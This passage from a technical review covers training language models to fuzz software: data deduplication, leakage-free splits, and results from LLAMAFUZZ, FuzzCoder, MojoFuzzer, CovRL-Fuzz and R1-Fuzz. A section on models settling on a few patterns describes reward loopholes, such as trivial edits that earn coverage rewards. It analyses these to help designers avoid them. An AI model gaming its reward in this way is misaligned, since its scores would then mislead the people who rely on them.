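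LLAMAFUZZ partly avoids this problem with a broader rule. It keeps an input that reaches a new path, runs known code a different number of times, or causes a crash. The last condition can let in thousands of inputs that trigger the same bug, so crashing inputs also need to be compared by the bug they trigger.

Software usually groups crashes by stack trace, the list of functions that were active when the program failed. This grouping is approximate because one bug can crash a program in several places. If a fixed version of the program exists, running the crashing inputs on it shows which crashes the fix prevents.

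No study appears to have trained the same fuzzing model on data reduced in each of these three ways. A cautious builder can first remove exact copies, then keep a few inputs for each distinct set of covered code and a few for each fault. The builder should compare mutation pairs as whole pairs, because otherwise the software will treat the "before" and "after" inputs as copies of each other and delete one of them.

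Harnesses are source code, so the text methods from the section on copied files apply to them. It is useful to add a coverage check, because two harnesses that look alike because they share a template can still test different functions.

### Keeping relatives apart from the test

The split between training and test data has to keep related inputs on the same side. If a random split puts 90% of inputs in the training set, a test input with three close relatives has a 99.9% chance of having at least one of them there. All descendants of a seed therefore belong on the same side, and so do all inputs for the same program if the model will later work on new programs.

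The builder should split harnesses by the library under test rather than by repository, because a harness for a well-known image library, for example, may exist in the library's own repository, in OSS-Fuzz and in several research projects.

### Learning from recorded successes

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce recorded answers. Three systems provide examples of such records. *LLMs are All You Need?* (Huang, Zhao and Chen, 2025) describes the most recent, MojoFuzzer, which tests the young programming language Mojo.

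| | LLAMAFUZZ (2024) | FuzzCoder (2024) | MojoFuzzer (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Write a mutated file | Choose where and how to mutate a file | Write Mojo programs |
| Training data | Pairs of inputs from AFL++ and FuzzBench | About 30,000 examples from eight programs | About 300 bug reports and 1,500 language samples |
| Base model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Six code models, 7 to 15 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
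| Main baselines | AFL++ and three other fuzzers | AFL, alone and with small neural networks | General models, a Mojo code model and two older fuzzers |

LLAMAFUZZ runs alongside AFL++, which continues its own mutations while the model runs. In 24-hour runs on Magma, the benchmark of reinserted bugs, LLAMAFUZZ triggered 47 distinct bugs and AFL++ triggered 46. AFL++ had ten runs and LLAMAFUZZ had three, so AFL++ had more chances to find rare bugs. Of the 43 bugs that both found, LLAMAFUZZ triggered 29 significantly faster, but it used graphics processors (GPUs) and AFL++ did not.

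The developers left Magma's experiment data out of the training set so that the model couldn't replay inputs that trigger its bugs. They were less strict in a second test, on 15 targets from real programs. These programs also appear in FuzzBench, so the model may have trained on inputs for some of them. LLAMAFUZZ covered 27% more branches than AFL++ on average in this test, but the gain ranged from 84% on one video decoder to almost nothing on five targets.

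FuzzCoder's model reads an input and lists positions to change, each with one of 12 operations, such as flipping a bit or adding a small number to a byte. With the best base model, DeepSeek-Coder, FuzzCoder produced an average of 75 crashing inputs per program, compared with 35 for AFL alone.

The number of crashing inputs is a poor measure of a fuzzer because one bug can produce many of them. On a program that splits TIFF images, FuzzCoder raised the number from 95 to 224, while line coverage stayed at 1.0% and branch coverage rose only from 1.4% to 1.6%. The extra crashes could all come from bugs that AFL had already found. Yang and colleagues also report no repeated runs. They tested the model on the same eight programs they had trained it on and split their examples at random, so their results don't show how well it would work on a new program.

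MojoFuzzer is closer to the case of training a model with very little data. Huang and colleagues trained its model in two stages, first on Mojo's grammar and library functions, then on descriptions of old bugs with the code that triggered them. During fuzzing, the system edits programs that call many functions or have complex logic. If a program scores low on these measures, the system rewrites the prompt and starts again.

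The team reports that 98% of MojoFuzzer's programs were valid and distinct, compared with 66% for a model trained to write Mojo and about 25% for GPT-4o. MojoFuzzer's programs called 77% of Mojo's library functions. It found 13 previously unknown bugs, nine of which Mojo's developers have fixed.

When the team switched off parts of the system, fine-tuning alone raised the share of valid programs from 60% to 88%, while careful prompts raised it to 75%. But the 60% starting figure is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10% the team reports elsewhere for an untrained, smaller Llama 2 model. The team doesn't report repeated runs or give each system equal machine time. The general models it tested are also old, and newer ones were probably trained on much more Mojo code.

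Mojo can call Python libraries, and the small training set led the system to do this too often. Huang and colleagues suspect that their prompts and training data overemphasized Mojo's connection with Python, and they reduced that emphasis after noticing the pattern in the output.

### Training test writers on fuzzing records

Inputs recorded during fuzzing can also help a model write unit tests, which call one function and check its result. He et al. took fuzz harnesses from Rust projects and turned each into a test template. They ran the fuzzer for a minute, then filled copies of the template with up to 100 of the inputs it had tried. This added 20,504 examples to 6,481 ordinary ones.

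They fine-tuned three code models with and without the extra examples and had them write tests for 164 short Rust functions.

| Base model | Tests that compile, ordinary examples | With fuzzing examples | Branch coverage, ordinary examples | With fuzzing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 54.9% | 59.2% | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 59.2% | 75.0% | 20.2% | 22.3% |
| CodeLlama | 65.9% | 75.0% | 17.6% | 21.7% |

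The extra examples helped every model, but some of the gain could come from less repetition rather than from anything specific to fuzzing. All models trained for 200 steps. If each of the eight GPUs processed 64 examples per step, the models made about 16 passes over the ordinary examples but fewer than four over the larger set.

The added examples also averaged about 4,700 tokens, while He and colleagues limited training examples to 512, so training may have cut off much of the fuzzing data. The experiment measured unit tests for small functions, so it doesn't show whether such training improves fuzzing.

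### Learning from coverage

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answers, because the reward comes from running the program on each input the model writes. *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018) described fuzzing as a reinforcement learning problem, with mutations as the actions that are rewarded.

Reinforcement learning is attractive in a field with few examples because every run produces a new measurement. Lin and colleagues built 16,338 questions from ten programs and trained on 90% of them. Each of the 1,000 training steps used 128 questions with eight answers per question, so about a million answers received a reward. Each question came up nearly nine times on average, but the model could give different answers each time and learn from the results.

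#### CovRL-Fuzz

In *CovRL*, Eom, Jeong and Kwon (2024) first replaced AFL's random changes to JavaScript programs with changes written by language models that had not been trained for fuzzing. The programs contained fewer errors, but with some of the models they reached 12 to 16% less code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, than with AFL's random changes. The researchers think this is probably due to the preference for common code described in the previous section.

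Their system, CovRL-Fuzz, blanks out parts of a JavaScript program and has a model with 220 million parameters fill them in. After the engine runs the result, the system assigns a reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | −1.0 |
| Other error, such as a wrong type or an undefined name | −0.5 |
| No error | 0.5 to 1, depending on the code reached |

The coverage part gives rare code more weight. For each location in the engine's code, the weight is

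weight = ln(N / (1 + d)) / √M

Here N is the number of distinct locations reached so far, d is the number of seeds that reached the given location, and M is the size of the table that records coverage. The system adds up the weights of all locations the program reached, counting each once, then takes the logarithm of the sum and maps the result to the range from 0.5 to 1.

Suppose earlier inputs have reached 10,000 locations and M is 65,536. Program A reaches 4,000 locations, each already reached by a thousand seeds. Program B reaches 450 such locations and 50 new ones. An older kind of reward divides the number of locations an input reaches by the total number reached so far.

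| Program | Known locations | New locations | Older reward | CovRL-Fuzz reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| B | 450 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

The weights greatly narrow the gap, but A still scores higher even though it found nothing new. CovRL-Fuzz avoids this problem by training only on programs that reached new code, which excludes A.

Eom and colleagues compared CovRL-Fuzz with six other fuzzer configurations on four JavaScript engines. After 24 hours, it had reached 8% to 69% more code than the best rival, depending on the engine. About half of the programs it generated still failed with errors. It also found 48 bugs, 39 of them previously unknown.

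In the comparison, all the fuzzers started from the same 100 seeds and ran five times, and CovRL-Fuzz's 24 hours included its training time. But CovRL-Fuzz used three GPUs. The team's JavaScript files also came largely from the test suites of the engines under test, so the results don't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar engine.

#### R1-Fuzz

Lin and colleagues give their model one specific branch to reach at a time, whereas a reward for reaching any new code gives no specific target. They run a known input and find a condition that evaluates one way, for example to false. The model receives that input and the source code of the functions leading to the condition, and has to write an input that makes the condition true. They train only on branches that another known input has reached, so each task is known to have a solution.

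| What the new input does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fails to reach the function containing the condition | Share of the path to it that matches, below 1 |
| Reaches the condition with the same outcome | 1 |
| Reaches the condition with the opposite outcome | 2 |
| Repeats the original input | 0.1 |

If the path to the condition runs through `main`, `f1`, `f2` and `f3`, and the new input executes `main`, `f1`, `f2` and `f4`, three of the four functions match, so the reward is 0.75.

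Partial rewards matter because the training method compares the eight answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The untrained model solved only 21% of the test questions within five attempts, so if training had rewarded only success, the model would have learned nothing from most questions at first.

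Training greatly improved performance on 1,640 test questions. The last column shows how many previously unknown bugs each model found when Lin and colleagues connected it to AFL++, which found one such bug on its own.

| Model | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within five attempts | New bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 9% | 21% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 33% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 40% | 9 |
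| o4-mini | 36% | 49% | 15 |
| R1-Fuzz-7B | 51% | 55% | 23 |

Real fuzzing was harder for R1-Fuzz-7B than the test. The model answered between 0.8% and 23% of questions correctly, depending on the program, because the questions now involved branches that no known input had reached. Some of those branches may have been impossible to reach.

Only part of the gain in coverage came from training. Averaged over the ten programs, AFL++ covered 36% more code with R1-Fuzz-7B than it did alone, and 21% more with the untrained version of the same model. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one raised coverage by 13% on average, but by only about 4% on the median program. Much of that average came from one JavaScript engine, where coverage rose by 74%. O4-mini covered more code than R1-Fuzz-7B on eight of the ten programs, although it found fewer bugs.

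Lin and colleagues split their questions at random and fuzzed the same ten programs they had trained on. They added the inputs that answer the training questions to the starting seeds, so those branches didn't come up again during fuzzing. This prevents direct repetition, but the training data still included other parts of each program's source code. The study doesn't test whether the skill transfers to programs outside the training set.

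Models that write fuzzing harnesses can be trained in a similar way. Featherless' *RLDriver 32B* (2026) describes a model trained on ten C and C++ libraries and rewarded for coverage, correctness, speed and proper handling of functions that depend on earlier calls. It gives no test results.

### When a model settles on a few patterns

A model trained on rewards can learn to repeat whatever reliably scores well. *A Review of Machine Learning Applications in Fuzzing* (2019) describes an agent whose reward depended on execution time and which learned to produce inputs that made the program stop quickly.

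A coverage reward can have similar loopholes. In R1-Fuzz, repeating the original input earns a reward of 0.1, but adding a harmless space would earn 1, because the input reaches the condition with the same outcome. The model evidently went beyond this, since it learned to solve half of the questions, but on harder questions such an edit would be a safe way to earn the reward.

The test scores suggest that training may have made R1-Fuzz-7B's answers more alike. With four more attempts at the questions it first missed, R1-Fuzz-7B solved only 9% of them. The untrained model solved 13% of the questions it had missed, and the three larger models solved 20 to 22% of theirs. But the questions R1-Fuzz-7B missed were probably also harder, which could explain part of the difference.

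Both reinforcement learning systems discourage large departures from an earlier version of the model. CovRL-Fuzz also gives extra weight to rare code, which helps because a pattern loses value as more seeds reach the same locations. During fuzzing, R1-Fuzz gives lower priority to branches it has already asked about many times. Without this rule, coverage was 3.8% lower.

A builder can check whether a model's outputs are becoming less varied during training by sampling 1,000 of them at regular intervals and counting how many different sets of code they reach. If this count falls while the average reward rises, the model is probably repeating itself. Saving versions of the model throughout training lets the builder return to an earlier one.

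Duplicates in the pre-training data might make the problem worse, but this is an inference, because no published experiment seems to have varied them and measured the effect on a model's fuzzing results. The Stack reports results for pairs of small models, one trained with near-duplicates and one without. Using such a pair as mutators in the same fuzzer would test the inference directly.

### A worked example: 40,000 harnesses

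The numbers in this example are invented. A builder who wants a model that writes C and C++ fuzzing harnesses collects 40,000 harnesses from public repositories. Removing exact copies leaves 21,000, and then stripping licence notices and comments and removing near-copies leaves 12,000.

One template alone had 400 copies, so three epochs over the original collection would have shown it to the model 1,200 times.

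The 12,000 harnesses test 1,500 libraries. The builder assigns whole libraries, with their forks, to one of three sets:

| Set | Libraries | Harnesses | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,200 | 9,600 | Adjusting the model |
| Validation | 150 | 1,200 | Choosing the number of epochs and other settings |
| Test | 150 | 1,200 | One final comparison |

Each training example has about 1,500 tokens of function declarations and a harness of about 500 tokens. The builder computes the loss only on the harness, so one epoch has 4.8 million target tokens. These are far too few to teach a model the C language, so the builder starts from an existing code model.

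The builder then trains separate copies of the model for one to six epochs, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. For every validation library, the model writes eight harnesses, or 1,200 in total. A harness counts as working if it builds, runs without crashing immediately and reaches the library's code.

| Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Working harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
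| 0 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 41% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 61% |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 57% |

Training loss keeps falling, but held-out loss is lowest after three epochs. The share of working harnesses is one percentage point higher after four epochs than after three, but this difference is within the margin of error for 1,200 attempts. The builder therefore chooses three epochs, which take less compute. After six epochs, the model predicts its training harnesses much better but writes worse harnesses for new libraries.

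If the working harnesses mostly call the same few functions, the next stage could be reinforcement learning with a coverage reward. This stage should use only the training libraries, because rewarding the model for its results on a test library would also train it on that library.

### A fair comparison

The final test should use programs that contributed no source code, inputs, harnesses, rewards or anything else to training. This excludes programs that share a large library with a training program. The base model's pre-training data may still include the test programs, so the test also needs to compare the specialised model with the base model.

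Every system in a comparison should start from the same seeds. If a model was trained on inputs in the file format being tested, the baseline fuzzer should receive those inputs too, as in the R1-Fuzz study. Otherwise the test may only show that extra inputs are useful.

A fair test of fuzzers must count the machine time used by the model. CovRL-Fuzz trains for about ten minutes after every two and a half hours of fuzzing, and Eom and colleagues rightly counted this time. The test must also count the cost of GPUs. If a GPU costs $3 an hour and a processor core costs $0.05, the money for one GPU would pay for 60 more cores of ordinary fuzzing. Every system should get the same budget, and the one-time cost of training should be reported separately.

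Fuzzing results depend heavily on chance, so each system needs several runs per program. Eom and colleagues compared their runs using the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the runs of two systems together and calculates how often chance alone would separate them at least as clearly. With three runs each, there are 20 ways to divide the six ranks between the two systems, so even if every run of one system beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, above the usual limit of 0.05. With five runs each, there are 252 ways, and complete separation gives 2/252, or 0.008. Five runs are therefore a sensible minimum, and detecting smaller differences takes more.

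The test should measure coverage and distinct faults. Fuzzers often count branches differently, so after each campaign the tester can run all saved inputs through one coverage tool. The tester should group crashes by cause and count each cause once. Previously unreported bugs are rare, so the tester can also use a benchmark with known bugs.

For the harness model in the example, the tester might choose 20 of the 150 test libraries and compare four sources of harnesses: the trained model, the same model before training, a strong general model with the same tools, and human authors. The same fuzzer runs every harness from the same seeds. Five 24-hour runs for each source on each library take 9,600 hours. If each run uses one core at $0.05 an hour, the fuzzing costs $480, not counting the cost of the models and of sorting the crashes.
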